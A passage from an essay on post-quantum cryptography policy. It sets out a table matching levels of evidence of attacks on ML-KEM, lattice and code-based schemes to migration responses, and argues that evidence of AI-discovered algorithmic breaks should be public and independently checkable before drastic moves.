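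Pimpale suggests that the signal should be AI finding efficient algorithms for problems people had assumed were hard. This is too vague, because such algorithms may be irrelevant to encryption or useless at real key sizes. A better signal would be specific to the encryption schemes and key sizes in use. The responses below are one possible plan.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| An attack on ML-KEM that improves on earlier ones but remains impractical | Use larger keys and keep hybrids |
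| A practical attack on ML-KEM alone | Replace it with a scheme based on different mathematics |
| Practical attacks on lattice schemes in general | Move to code-based schemes and start delivering secrets for the substitute |
| Practical attacks on both lattices and codes | Switch to intermediaries wherever elliptic curves are not enough |
| A usable method for breaking every key agreement protocol | Switch to intermediaries, after checking that symmetric encryption survives |

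Delivery has to start before the final switch because it takes so long. If it took five years and began only when the last public-key scheme was broken, strangers would have no secure way to communicate in the meantime. If it began when one of the two main post-quantum families was broken, they could still use the other during delivery, though possibly not for long.

The evidence should also be public. According to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*, improvements to Anthropic's lattice algorithm could change the review group's assessment of the standards. Outsiders can follow any such improvements, but they can't follow the discoveries announced on 2 December. An unexplained warning may be enough reason to install a better public-key algorithm, since users lose little if the warning is mistaken. Moving everyone to intermediaries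 would reduce their privacy far more and be hard to reverse, so it should require a demonstration that independent cryptographers can check.
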